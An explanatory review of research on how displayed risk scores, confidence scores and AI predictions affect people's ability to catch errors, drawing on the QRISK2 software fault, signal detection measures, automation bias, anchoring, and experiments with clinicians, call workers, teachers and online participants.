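# How displayed probability estimates affect people's ability to catch errors in automated outputs

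## The checking task and how error detection is measured

Many automated systems produce a number as their result or show one alongside it, such as a patient's risk of heart disease, a forecast, or a stated chance that an answer is right. A displayed estimate is any such probability or numerical prediction that the person checking the output can see. The estimate might help this person, the checker, notice a mistake, or it might make the mistake easier to accept. Memory is also relevant, because anyone who checks a calculation has to hold some figures in mind while working on others. No known experiment has varied both the display of an estimate and the load on the checker's memory, so the evidence on the two comes from separate studies.

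A fault in British medical software illustrates the checking task. General practitioners (GPs) decide whom to treat using QRISK2, an algorithm that estimates a person's chance of a heart attack or stroke over the next ten years. In June 2016, the UK's regulator of medicines and medical devices, MHRA (2016), reported that the version of QRISK2 in TPP's patient-record system, SystmOne, had produced incorrect scores for some patients, which might be too high or too low. In a letter from NHS England to GP practices, *In full*, Geddes wrote that TPP had identified the fault that April and that scores dating back to 2009 might be inaccurate. TPP put the number of affected patients at between 260,000 and 270,000, according to Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016).

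Suppose the screen shows 8% for one of them. The GP knows the patient's age, blood pressure and history, and must decide whether the software calculated the risk correctly. The figure is wrong if a sound method, applied to the right data, would have given a different one. But 8% looks plausible, and the patient's later health won't show whether it was correct, since about eight in every hundred people with a correctly calculated risk of 8% will go on to have a heart attack or stroke. Most of the errors were small, but a small error near 10% could change the treatment, because the guidance of the time recommended statins for people whose risk exceeded 10% and for whom lifestyle changes had not worked or were unsuitable. Geddes named the crossing of a threshold as the main clinical risk.

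### What the displayed number refers to

In the QRISK2 case, the displayed estimate is itself the output. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar arrangement in radiology, where a tool analyses head scans for bleeding, highlights suspect regions and shows a haemorrhage-probability score. The checker cannot use such an estimate as evidence that the system is right, because the estimate is what they are checking.

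A confidence score, by contrast, accompanies another output and gives the chance that this output is correct. A dosing program might return 340 mg with a 92% chance that this dose is right. The score changes from case to case, so it can direct a checker's attention to doubtful answers if wrong answers tend to get lower scores. This tendency is separate from calibration, which is how closely the stated confidence matches the share of outputs that are correct at that confidence, and from accuracy, which is how often the system is right. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) presents a mathematical model in which a person may make better decisions with a less accurate system than with a more accurate one, if the less accurate system's scores separate its right answers from its wrong ones more sharply.

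Some systems come with an overall accuracy rate, such as "correct in 90% of cases". This figure is the same for every output, so it doesn't indicate which outputs are wrong. It can give a checker reason to object more or less readily to all outputs, and it may affect how carefully they check.

These three numbers are easy to confuse on a screen. If a program classifies a patient as healthy and prints "90%" underneath, the number could be the patient's chance of being ill (which would contradict the label), the chance that "healthy" is correct, or the program's accuracy on past patients. Experimental results for one of these numbers do not automatically apply to the others.

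### What can be wrong with an output

An arithmetic error is a mistake in applying a sound method to sound data, and a checker can find it by redoing the calculation. A reasoning error is a mistake in choosing the steps. In a letter, Geddes reminded GPs not to use QRISK2 for people with type 1 diabetes or established cardiovascular disease, whom they should regard as high-risk without any calculation. A score for such a patient may be arithmetically correct but should not be displayed, and a checker has to know the rule to catch the error.

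The SystmOne fault was an error in the input data. According to Digital Health, TPP said that the tool lacked some clinical codes and that faulty mapping between QRISK2's coding system and SystmOne's made the problem worse. The errors arose when the software filled in the calculator from the patient's record. GPs who cleared the form and typed the data in by hand got a score free of the mapping error, and the online version of QRISK2 was unaffected. A GP who doubted a score and recalculated it from the pre-filled fields would therefore have got the same wrong figure. Comparing the fields with the patient's actual history would have been more likely to reveal the error.

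Errors differ in what it takes to catch them. Some require mental arithmetic, some require knowing when a method applies, and others require checking a second document. A researcher who plants all three kinds in one test and reports only the overall share caught is averaging over them, even though a displayed estimate could well help people catch one kind and make another harder to catch.

### Detection, false alarms, sensitivity and criterion

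Two rates describe a checker's performance. The detection rate, H, is the share of wrong outputs that the checker flags or corrects. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of correct outputs that the checker wrongly flags or changes. Both are necessary, as the entry on signal detection theory in OECS, the *Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science*, shows with a memory test. A participant sees 25 faces, then sees the same 25 again and answers "yes, I saw this one" every time. The participant may have an excellent memory, or no memory and a habit of saying yes. A test of checkers that contains only wrong outputs has the same defect, because it cannot distinguish a checker who is good at spotting errors from one who flags everything.

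Signal detection theory, which took its modern form in the early 1950s, offers a way to pull the two apart. It assumes that each output leaves the checker with some amount of evidence that a mistake is present, perhaps no more than a feeling that the figure is too low. Wrong outputs produce more of this evidence on average, but the amounts vary, and some correct outputs look more suspicious than some wrong ones. The checker objects whenever the evidence passes a cut-off. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average evidence from wrong outputs and the average evidence from right ones, in units of their spread. The criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between those two averages. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas, with H and F as above:

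d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z converts a rate into the point on the bell curve, counted in standard deviations from the centre, below which that share of the curve lies. A rate of 50% has a z of 0, 84% has a z of about 1, and 16% has a z of about −1. A d′ of 0 means the checker cannot tell wrong outputs from right ones. A positive c means the checker wants more than the neutral amount of evidence before objecting, and a negative c means less. Stanislaw and Todorov warn that some authors leave out the minus sign, so a positive c can have opposite meanings in different papers.

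In an invented example, a checker who sees no probability estimate flags 60% of wrong outputs and 20% of right ones. With the estimate displayed, the same checker flags 40% of wrong outputs and 8% of right ones. The lower rows of the table assume 1,000 outputs, 100 of them wrong.

| | Estimate hidden | Estimate shown |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate, H | 60% | 40% |
| False-alarm rate, F | 20% | 8% |
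| z(H) | 0.253 | −0.253 |
| z(F) | −0.842 | −1.405 |
| Sensitivity, d′ | about 1.10 | about 1.15 |
| Criterion, c | about 0.29 | about 0.83 |
| Wrong outputs caught, of 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Right outputs flagged, of 900 | 180 | 72 |
| Correct judgements, of 1,000 | 780 | 868 |

With the estimate displayed, the checker catches a third fewer errors but distinguishes right outputs from wrong ones about as well as before. The checker's criterion has shifted, so it now takes considerably more evidence to prompt an objection. Overall accuracy rises from 78% to about 87%, because right outputs are much more common than wrong ones and the checker now objects to fewer of them. Researchers who reported only accuracy would conclude that the display helped, although a checker who accepted every output would score higher still, at 90%. If half the outputs were wrong instead of a tenth, the same rates of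 catching errors and of objecting to right outputs would give an accuracy of 70% without the estimate and 66% with it, and the researchers would conclude that the display did harm.

Per thousand outputs, the display in this example adds 20 missed errors and prevents 108 needless objections. It therefore does more harm than good if a missed error is more than 5.4 times as harmful as a needless objection, which is often the case in medicine.

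Shifting the criterion is therefore not a fault in itself. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) shows that the best strategy for a person aided by a system that sorts cases into two classes is to use one criterion when the system has raised an alert and another when it has not. By the same logic, a checker has good reason to want stronger evidence before rejecting an answer with a trustworthy confidence score of 98%. People seem to make this adjustment too weakly. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (2020) reviews experiments in which participants shifted their criteria too little when they used a visual cue to help detect a sound, or a red or green light to help make simulated production decisions. These simple tasks are not much like checking a calculation, but the results are evidence against the assumption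 that people always give an automated signal too much weight.

The right remedy also depends on whether the criterion or sensitivity has changed. Stanislaw and Todorov mention factory inspectors, who often catch fewer faulty items as a shift wears on. This is usually because their criterion has changed, and a remedy for that would fail if their sensitivity had declined instead. Likewise, instructions or incentives might help if a displayed estimate makes checkers more reluctant to object, but if it makes them worse at seeing mistakes, they need better evidence or more time.

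The measure d′ is independent of the criterion only if the evidence from wrong outputs and the evidence from right outputs are both normally distributed, with equal spread. Stanislaw and Todorov call the assumption of equal spread particularly suspect. Researchers cannot test it with flag-or-accept answers alone, so they have to ask checkers to rate on a scale how sure they are. Because the assumption may not hold, the difference between 1.10 and 1.15 in the example is too small to be meaningful.

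Small samples also cause problems. A participant who sees five wrong outputs and catches all five has a detection rate of 100%, for which z is infinite. The most common correction replaces 5 out of 5 with 4.5 out of 5. Another adds 0.5 to every participant's counts of hits and false alarms, and 1 to the totals they are divided by, which turns 5 out of 5 into 5.5 out of 6. Experiments on rare errors often have this problem because they keep wrong outputs few to be realistic, even though measuring detection well requires many.

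Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed using this theory as a framework for how people detect inaccurate and unfair outputs, at a time when laws such as the EU's AI Act call for human oversight of high-risk systems. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* used the theory in two online experiments to measure how well participants validated information that an AI system had extracted from documents or other sources. Both the information participants received beforehand and the design of what they saw during the task affected their performance.

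### Following advice, trusting a system and catching its errors

Much of the research on people and automated predictions does not measure error detection. In a common method, people make a judgement, see the system's, and can then revise their own. The usual measure is the weight of advice, which *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) gives as (F − I) / (A − I), where I is the initial judgement, A the advice and F, here, the final judgement. If a pathologist puts the share of tumour cells in a tissue image at 40%, sees that the system has 60%, and settles on 50%, the weight of advice is 0.5. It is the same whether the true share is 60% and the advice brought the pathologist closer to it, or the true share is 40% and the advice made a correct answer wrong.

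Acceptance rates also fail to show how well people detect errors. Suppose two checkers each review 1,000 outputs, 100 of them wrong, and each accept 850. One rejects all 100 wrong outputs and 50 right ones. The other rejects 15 wrong outputs and 135 right ones, about what random rejection would produce. Both "followed the system" 85% of the time. Researchers therefore have to report results for right and wrong outputs separately. A study that gives only an average across the two cannot show how well people detect errors, however large its sample.

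Trust ratings are an even less direct measure of error detection, because questionnaires record an attitude, and a person who distrusts a system in general may still miss a particular mistake. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compared people at the United States Military Academy with the general public, collected trust ratings and counted how often participants switched to the aid's recommendation. It analysed accuracy separately, on the grounds that neither measure captured the consequences of relying on a faulty aid.

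Some work on advice uses signal detection theory with the labels reversed. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a hit is the acceptance of correct advice and a false alarm is the acceptance of wrong advice. If these rates covered all outputs, converting to error detection would leave d′ the same and change the sign of c. But *Beyond AI advice* counts only cases in which the person's initial decision differed from the system's. This excludes cases in which the person independently made the same mistake as the system, which are among the hardest errors for a checker to catch.

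In their account of human oversight, Gaube and colleagues define error detection as identifying inadequate behaviour by the system and deciding whether to override it. They distinguish it from handover, in which a person takes control when the system fails, and from the more demanding goal of intervening on wrong outputs while relying on right ones, to the point where person and system together outperform either alone. Identifying an error and deciding to override it are separate steps, so a checker may notice that a figure looks wrong but let it stand because objecting takes effort or may start an argument. This counts as a miss in the detection rate.

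### Automation bias and anchoring

Automation bias means accepting an automated output, or the absence of one, in place of one's own scrutiny. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) quotes an older formulation, the use of an automated result "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". In an error of commission, the person adopts a wrong output, as when a GP acts on a faulty risk score. In an error of omission, the person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a radiologist overlooks a bleed that the radiology tool did not highlight. Many experiments can detect only errors of commission. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, for example, participants could make corrections only when they had a recommendation in front of them.

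A missed error does not prove automation bias, because the checker might have missed it anyway. To account for this, Rosbach and colleagues had 28 pathology experts estimate tumour-cell percentages in 20 images, first alone and then, after a two-week gap, with an AI prediction. They measured how often a wrong prediction overturned a correct estimate and found a rate of about 7%, though overall performance improved with the AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people doing an annotation task were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when the correction took extra work. The size of the bias in professional work is less certain. Of the studies that *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) collected, nine found automation bias and four did not. Several of the nine used online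 workers with no stake in the task. The few that gave experts a realistic version of their own work found much weaker effects, and the four that found no bias had all tested experts in this way too.

Anchoring is the tendency for a numerical judgement to shift towards a number already seen. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated in 1974 that even an irrelevant number has this effect. A system's prediction is seldom irrelevant, which makes the bias harder to identify. Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's figure influenced the final estimate nearly as much as the expert's own first estimate, but they also note that moving halfway towards independent, well-intentioned advice is generally rational. Anchoring can make a checker miss an error by narrowing the gap between the checker's estimate and the displayed figure. Suppose the correct risk is 14%, the screen shows 9%, and the GP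 objects to any gap of more than three points. A GP who makes a rough estimate before looking might get 14% and object. A GP whose estimate has shifted halfway towards the displayed figure gets 11.5% and accepts it. Anchoring also prevents some false alarms. If 9% is correct and the GP's rough estimate would have been 13%, the halfway figure is 11%, and the GP no longer objects. As long as anchoring narrows every gap in the same proportion, it lowers both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate and leaves d′ unchanged, so in the data it looks just like a stricter criterion for objecting. Sensitivity would fall if wrong figures shifted estimates more than correct ones, or if the GP stopped working out an estimate at all after seeing the 9%.

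## When the displayed estimate is itself wrong

To test whether people catch a wrong estimate, researchers need an estimate they know is wrong and a checker who is free to change it. A comparison group that never sees the estimate also helps. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments of this kind, two with such a comparison group. In all, 3,800 online workers estimated apartment prices with the help of a statistical model.

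### Overpriced apartments

The apartments were on the Upper West Side of New York City, and the screen listed eight features of each, such as floor area, number of bathrooms and distance from the subway. One version of the model used all eight features. The other used only two, pricing each apartment at $350,000 per bathroom plus $1,000 per square foot, minus $260,000. Participants saw either a clear model, with its weights on the screen, or a black box, which displayed only the predicted price. This made four groups, and the first two experiments had a fifth group with no model. The four model groups saw the same predictions for every apartment but one, so differences in their behaviour had to come from how the screen presented the model.

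Both versions of the model badly overvalue small apartments with many bathrooms because they ignore the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms. The last two apartments in the test were of this kind. Apartment 11 had one bedroom, two bathrooms and 750 square feet, so the two-feature model valued it at 2 × $350,000 + 750 × $1,000 − $260,000 = $1,190,000. It had sold for $649,000. Apartment 12, which was made up for the test, had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and both versions valued it at about $1.5 million. Because it had no sale price, the researchers could measure only how far participants moved away from the model's figure.

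Participants gave their own price and did not have to flag errors. The researchers counted a large departure from an inflated prediction as a correction. This is a looser measure than a detection rate, because someone who takes off $100,000 may have noticed the extra bathrooms or may lower every prediction.

In the first experiment, 1,250 participants practised on ten apartments, learning the true price after each, and then estimated the prices of twelve new ones without feedback. For each new apartment, participants with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate. On the ten ordinary apartments among the twelve, they were more accurate than the group without a model, although they would have done better by copying the prediction. On apartment 11, their estimates were more accurate than the model's, but their errors were larger than those of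 the group without a model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that anchoring explains these larger errors.

Showing people how the model worked did not help them correct it. For apartment 12, participants with a clear model stayed closer to the inflated price than those with a black box. For apartment 11, the groups did not differ significantly in their distance from the model's price, but participants with a clear model ended up further from the true price. The number of features had no strong effect for either apartment.

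To check whether unfamiliarity with Manhattan prices had affected the results, the researchers ran a second experiment with 750 new participants and divided the prices by ten, which brought them close to the US median. The results were nearly the same. A model again helped participants on ordinary apartments and hurt them on apartment 11, and participants with a clear model again made smaller corrections for apartment 12.

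The difference between clear and black-box models disappeared in the third experiment, which had 1,000 new participants. Both groups corrected the model's prices for the two unusual apartments about equally. The procedure had also changed. Participants priced all twelve apartments before they knew that a model was involved, then went through them again, saw their own first price and the model's, and gave a final price.

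Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons for the change. One is that participants anchored on a number they had entered. In the first two experiments, their guess at the model's prediction stayed on the screen while they chose a final price. Participants with a clear model could work out its inflated prediction fairly well, so they had a high number in front of them. Those with a black box wrongly assumed the model would allow for the odd layout, so they guessed too low, and the low guess may then have pulled their own price in the right direction. In the third experiment, everyone saw their own earlier price instead.

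The other suggested reason is information overload. A screen full of weights and sums may distract people from the apartment itself, so they overlook that it has three bathrooms and only one bedroom. Participants who first priced the apartment without the model had a chance to notice this.

The fourth experiment, with 800 new participants, tested the overload explanation separately. The researchers no longer asked participants to guess the model's prediction, which removed the number that had stayed on the screen. They used only the two-feature model and presented two invented apartments, each with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The smaller had 350 square feet, and the model valued it at $1.14 million. The researchers used a message in red to alert half of the participants to the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and ask them to take it into account.

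Without the message, participants with a clear model again stayed closer to the inflated prices than those with a black-box model, so anchoring on a guessed prediction cannot fully explain this. With the message, participants moved further from the model's prices, and the difference between the two groups was no longer significant.

These results fit the overload explanation but don't establish it, because the researchers neither measured nor varied the load on participants' working memory. Visible weights might also mislead people by seeming to justify the price, as with $350,000 for each of three bathrooms. The message would have countered this effect too, because it told participants which apartments to doubt and why. It appeared only where the model was wrong, but software that searches for unusual cases would sometimes attach such a message to a correct prediction. The experiment gives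 no false-alarm rate for that situation.

Explanations had a similar drawback in medicine. Khanna, Wang and colleagues, in *AI Transparency Paradox*, gave 257 medical students diagnostic advice from an AI system. Adding explanations raised the students' accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when the advice was wrong. The students seem to have become more willing to agree with the advice whether or not it was right, which would be a change in criterion with little change in sensitivity.

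A general warning gives a checker less information than a message about a particular case, but it may still make people more alert. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of participants who had received information about AI errors said afterwards that they had noticed some, compared with 81.6% of those who had not received it. Participants reported only whether they had noticed any errors, so the results do not show how many each person caught.

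### Wrong scores shown and withheld

The first two apartment experiments had no-model groups, so they directly compare showing a wrong estimate with withholding it. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, made a similar comparison with 259 clinicians in nine US states. The clinicians read about patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure and decided whether to treat each one for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. A patient could have any combination of the three, or none. An AI model scored each condition from 0 to 100, and a score above 50 meant the condition was likely.

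Every clinician handled three cases without AI and then six with it. Three of those six cases included at least one score that the researchers had listed as potentially harmful. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all the scores and 134 to see a notice that the model "defers to you" in place of each listed score. About 11% of the listed scores were correct, to imitate an imperfect filter. The table covers only the decisions to which the listed scores applied.

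| | No AI | Wrong scores shown | Wrong scores withheld, with a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treatment given when not needed | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Treatment omitted when needed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Clinicians were 12 percentage points less accurate when they saw the wrong scores, giving more unnecessary treatments and omitting more necessary ones. When a notice replaced the scores, unnecessary treatment returned to its earlier level, but clinicians still omitted more necessary treatments than before. They may have taken the missing score to mean that the condition was absent, even though they had been required to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this.

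The comparison with the no-AI cases has weaknesses because those cases always came first, so tiredness or practice could explain some of the difference, and because Jabbour and colleagues found a problem with the case selection after collecting the data. Random assignment makes the comparison between the two AI groups sounder, but those groups differ by only five points in accuracy, and the researchers tested each against the no-AI cases, not against each other. The table also contains almost no correct scores, so it cannot show how often clinicians would have rejected a correct score.

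Wrong suggestions shown without a probability estimate can mislead people in the same way. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, participants sorted patterns of dark and light cells, either alone or with suggestions from a biased AI. The task was easy, and people rarely made mistakes on most patterns. But the assisted group made more mistakes than the unassisted group on the type of pattern for which the AI's suggestions were misleading.

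### Miscalculated scores on a child-welfare hotline

Call workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, appear to have resisted wrong estimates better than the participants in these experiments. The workers answer a hotline about possible child abuse or neglect and decide whether the county should investigate. In August 2016, the county gave them the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses public records to produce a risk score from 1 to 20. If the tool predicts a high enough risk that a child will be removed from home, it also displays a mandatory flag, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation.

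The county later discovered that database queries had returned zeros for information that was in the records. As a result, some of the displayed scores were wrong, although most were right or nearly right. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions in a dataset of 11,802 reports.

The workers did pay attention to the tool. They investigated 58% of the cases that deserved a mandatory flag according to the recalculated scores before it was introduced, and 71% afterwards. But they often departed from it when it was wrong. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the cases whose true score was higher and around 30% of the others. They were also about equally likely to investigate a case that deserved a mandatory flag regardless of the score displayed,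 even if the displayed risk of removal was more than 12 points too low.

They were less successful at catching scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all cases with a mandatory flag and 57% of those flagged by mistake. Below the highest range of scores, they treated overestimates much like correct scores.

The workers could also draw on what they had heard in the call, which did not enter into the score, and could open the administrative records, which still showed the correct history. The tool displayed neither an explanation nor the values that went into the score. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that workers who saw the wrong values might have discovered the fault, or might have trusted the summary and left the original records unopened.

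Later events suggest that many of the call workers' departures from the displayed scores were justified. Among investigated cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, social workers decided to provide services in more than half of those with an underestimated score, compared with 15% of the others. This evidence is partial because nobody knows what an investigation would have found in the cases that the call workers closed.

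The main difficulty is that the errors were not random. A query that wrongly returns zero lowers the score only for families with a recorded history, so the underestimated cases may have been ones in which the call or the record was plainly alarming. A worker could have decided to investigate for that reason without suspecting the score, and the data do not record whether workers noticed the errors.

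The data also don't show what the same worker would have done with a different score, because each report to the hotline had only one displayed score. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a study of college admissions, examines only whether different scores lead to different decisions about the same person, not whether the scores are right. The 57% figure could mean that workers recognized many of the mistaken flags, or that the flags led them to investigate families they would otherwise have left alone. An experiment could settle this, but as De-Arteaga and colleagues point out, deliberately giving wrong scores to real child-abuse cases would be unethical.

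### When the checker has no other evidence

Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, gave checkers much less information. Their participants, mostly students in Switzerland, predicted the percentile ranks of real American high-school students in a mathematics test. For each student, they saw nine facts and a recommended prediction from either a statistical model or another person. They knew that both sources were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. Of the 292 participants, 184 could change the recommendation, which the software had already entered as their answer. The others had to accept it.

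In Sele and Chugunova's study, the 184 monitors adjusted 64% of the recommendations with small errors and 60% of those with large errors, defined as at least 26 percentiles away from the student's actual result. Their adjustments averaged 11.3 percentiles for small errors and 9.6 for large ones. If an adjustment counts as an objection and a small error counts as a correct output, d′ is z(0.60) − z(0.64), or about −0.1. By this rough calculation, the monitors could not tell good recommendations from bad ones. Their changes also made predictions slightly worse overall. Their final predictions were off by 18.0 percentiles on average, compared with 17.4 for participants who could not change the recommendations.

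The monitors had little information that could reveal a large error, so their results don't show that people can't recognise one. They saw the same nine facts that the model used, and nobody told them how earlier predictions had turned out. The model would have made its largest errors on students who did far better or worse than their profiles suggested, and nothing on the screen identified those students. Many of the recommendations may have been reasonable forecasts about unusual students, whereas the faulty QRISK2 scores were miscalculated. The monitors also had no way to find out that a student had, say, been ill on the day of the test, while an Allegheny call worker could look up a family's missing history.

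The monitors knew that the model was usually off by 15 to 20 percentiles, but they had no evidence about any particular student beyond the profile. Without such evidence, a person has little basis for deciding which estimates to change, so the monitors would have done better to accept them all. They adjusted 63% of the recommendations anyway. The participants who priced ordinary apartments made the same mistake when they departed from a model that was more accurate than they were.

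In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), professional radiologists also performed better on average when they were given contextual information that the AI did not have, but not when they were given the AI's predictions. They gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as statistically independent of their own information. Assuming independence matters for checking because a radiologist and the AI can misread an image for the same reason, which makes their agreement weaker confirmation than it seems. The averages combine right and wrong predictions, so they do not measure how well radiologists caught the AI's errors.

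### The size of the error

Larger errors should be easier to catch when the checker has something to compare them with. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after errors had been planted in some of the ratings. The experts caught 29% of two-point errors, 41% of three-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. Given one planted error and one correct rating, they agreed less with the planted error 77% of the time. Under the usual assumptions of signal detection theory, this corresponds to a d′ of about 1.0.

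Sele and Chugunova's monitors, by contrast, intervened less as errors grew. The difference is probably due to the evidence each group could see. The experts could compare a rating with the video, which conflicts more obviously with a rating four points too high than with one two points too high. In the student forecasts, the size of the error depended on a test result that the monitors could not see. A larger error is therefore easier to catch only if the checker has something to measure it against. Even with the video, the experts missed almost half of the four-point errors, and they rarely revised their own ratings even though they often recognised a problem in the AI's.

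### Identical wrong grades with different labels

The direction of an error can also affect how people treat it. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, randomly assigned 1,339 Greek teachers to four versions of a grading task. Each teacher saw a piece of student work with a grade of 5 out of 10 and a list marking its five answers correct or incorrect. The grade was too harsh in two versions, where four answers were correct and the fair grade was 8, and too lenient in the other two, where only one answer was correct and the fair grade was 2. The researchers told half the teachers that a colleague had given the 5 and the other half that an AI system had.

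Teachers then entered the grade they thought the work deserved, and Goulas and colleagues measured how far it was from the fair grade. A teacher who kept the 5 would be three points away. In the harsh version, the average distance was 1.38 points with the human label and 1.58 with the AI label, a difference of about 14%. After adjusting for the teachers' characteristics, subjects and counties, the researchers estimated that the AI label increased the distance by 0.30 points, or 22% of the average under the human label. In the lenient version, the average distance was 1.93 points with the human label and 1.81 with the AI label, and the label made no significant difference.

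This experiment tests the effect of the label, not the effect of displaying a grade. Every teacher saw a 5 before grading the work, so the results cannot show how much of the remaining distance from the fair grade came from seeing a wrong number. Some teachers might have departed from the fair grade anyway, for example by giving credit for effort. The experiment does show that people can correct the same wrong number less, given the same evidence against it, if they believe that an AI produced it and if it errs on the strict side.

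The label had no effect in the lenient version, but under either label teachers left a larger error than in the harsh version, about 60% of the original. They may have been unwilling to take marks away from a student. The Allegheny workers also handled errors better in one direction, departing more clearly from scores that were too low than from scores that were too high. Failing to investigate a child in danger is the graver mistake in their job, which may make a low score easier to override. However, the tasks and the consequences of mistakes differ, and neither study establishes a general rule about high and low numbers.

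The reason for the label effect is uncertain. In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou says that when an AI is strict, "people read that as competence". The paper supports this with teachers' ratings of the grader's ability and responsibility, but the teachers gave these ratings after entering their own grades, so they could have chosen ratings to match what they had just done. The average ratings also fit this explanation poorly, because teachers rated the AI as less able than the human colleague in both versions, though the gap was smaller in the harsh one.

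A label had no such effect on the apartment prices either. In their third experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues told one group that the black-box predictions came from a human expert, and that group followed them about as closely as others followed a model's. But the participants were not teachers, and the comparison covered ordinary apartments, not large errors in opposite directions. Sele and Chugunova found that monitors were as likely to adjust a model's recommendation as a person's, but made smaller adjustments to the model's.

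### Whether expertise helps

Specialist training offers some protection, though the evidence is thin. In the study by Jabbour and colleagues, wrong scores reduced the accuracy of nurse practitioners and physician assistants by 18 percentage points and that of physicians, who have longer training, by 10. Clinicians who had already used decision-support software lost 9 points, compared with 12 for those who had not. The researchers describe these comparisons as exploratory and did not test whether the differences were significant. The more experienced users were also older and more likely to be physicians, so familiarity with the software may not explain their slightly smaller loss.

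Among the Greek teachers, whether a harsh grade was labelled as AI or human made the most difference to those who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology. Monash Business School presents these teachers as the least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade. The paper's claim is more cautious because the confidence intervals of some groups overlap. The measure is also the difference between the two labels within each group, so a group with a large difference could still correct more of the error, under both labels, than a group with none.

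Knowing a subject is also different from having practised the task without assistance. The pathologists tested by Rosbach and colleagues had first judged every image unaided, and they seldom replaced a correct estimate with a wrong prediction. The Allegheny workers had learned to judge calls from the conversation and the raw records before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues suspect that this helped them. It is an open question whether workers who have seen a score since their first day would be as ready to disregard it.

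## Seeing the estimate before or after judging

The system's estimate cannot anchor a figure that the checker worked out before seeing it, so a common proposal is to hide the estimate until the checker has made a judgement. In experiments, people who have not yet seen a wrong estimate judge better than people who have, but many of them abandon a correct judgement once the wrong estimate appears.

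### The gap between two figures

A GP who objects whenever the displayed risk differs from their own estimate by more than three points is using a rule that can be applied to any displayed figure. Suppose a loan officer flags any score more than 25 points from their own estimate. If the officer puts an applicant's risk of default at 40% and the software then displays 80%, the gap is 40 points and the officer flags the score. If the officer sees the 80% first and moves halfway towards it, their estimate becomes 60%, the gap shrinks to 20 points, and they don't flag the error.

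In general, let e be the estimate the checker would have made alone, s the displayed estimate, t the tolerance, and w the share of the distance that the checker moves towards s. The checker objects when

(1 − w) × |s − e| > t

Moving halfway (w = 0.5) doubles the effective tolerance, so the officer notices only errors of more than 50 points. The officer catches the error in the example only if w is below 0.375. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025) includes a similar quantity, an "anchor weight", in a model of AI-assisted decisions, and applies it only when people examine the AI's recommendation before making their own judgement.

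If w reaches 1, the gap disappears and the checker catches nothing. *When Are Two Lists Better than One?* (2023) proves a related result for choosing the best item from a list that an algorithm has ranked. If a person treats the algorithm's ranking as the truth, the two together are less likely to pick the best item than the algorithm alone, because the person adds mistakes but no new information.

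The gap model leaves out checking a calculation line by line. A checker who finds 17 × 6 = 92 halfway down the page has caught an error without any opinion about the final answer. The model also uses the checker's own estimate as the standard, although the loan officer may be wrong. And it covers only noticing the gap, not the separate decision to override the software.

### How far a displayed probability pulls

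In *Trusting the AI rather than the expert?*, Wunderlich, Reis and colleagues (2026) measured how much displayed probabilities influenced people's own estimates, using forecasts for the 2024 Olympic Games. Across three online experiments, one each for men's football, handball and field hockey, 273 people estimated the probability that a named team would win a match. For each match, they saw either no forecast or one attributed to an AI or a human expert. The researchers had actually created these forecasts by raising or lowering a realistic probability derived from betting odds. The high and low versions differed by about 15 percentage points on average.

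Participants' estimates were 4.75 points higher when they saw the high forecast than when they saw the low one, which is about a third of the difference between the two forecasts. Forecasts labeled as coming from an AI influenced estimates slightly more than those labeled as coming from an expert, but the 1.3-point difference was not statistically significant. Participants were more confident in their own estimates with the AI label than with the expert label, by about 0.1 on a six-point scale. They were also more confident with a forecast from either source than with none.

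About half of the participants said afterwards that neither the AI nor the expert had been helpful, yet the forecasts shifted these participants' estimates by 2.7 points. Checkers' own reports are therefore poor evidence of whether a displayed number influenced them.

These experiments measure anchoring, not error detection, because both versions of each forecast were plausible and nobody had to flag a wrong one. But the size of the shift gives a realistic value for w in the gap model, about one third. At that value, the loan officer's gap shrinks from 40 points to 27, and the officer still catches the error. The officer would miss a 35-point error that they would have caught unaided.

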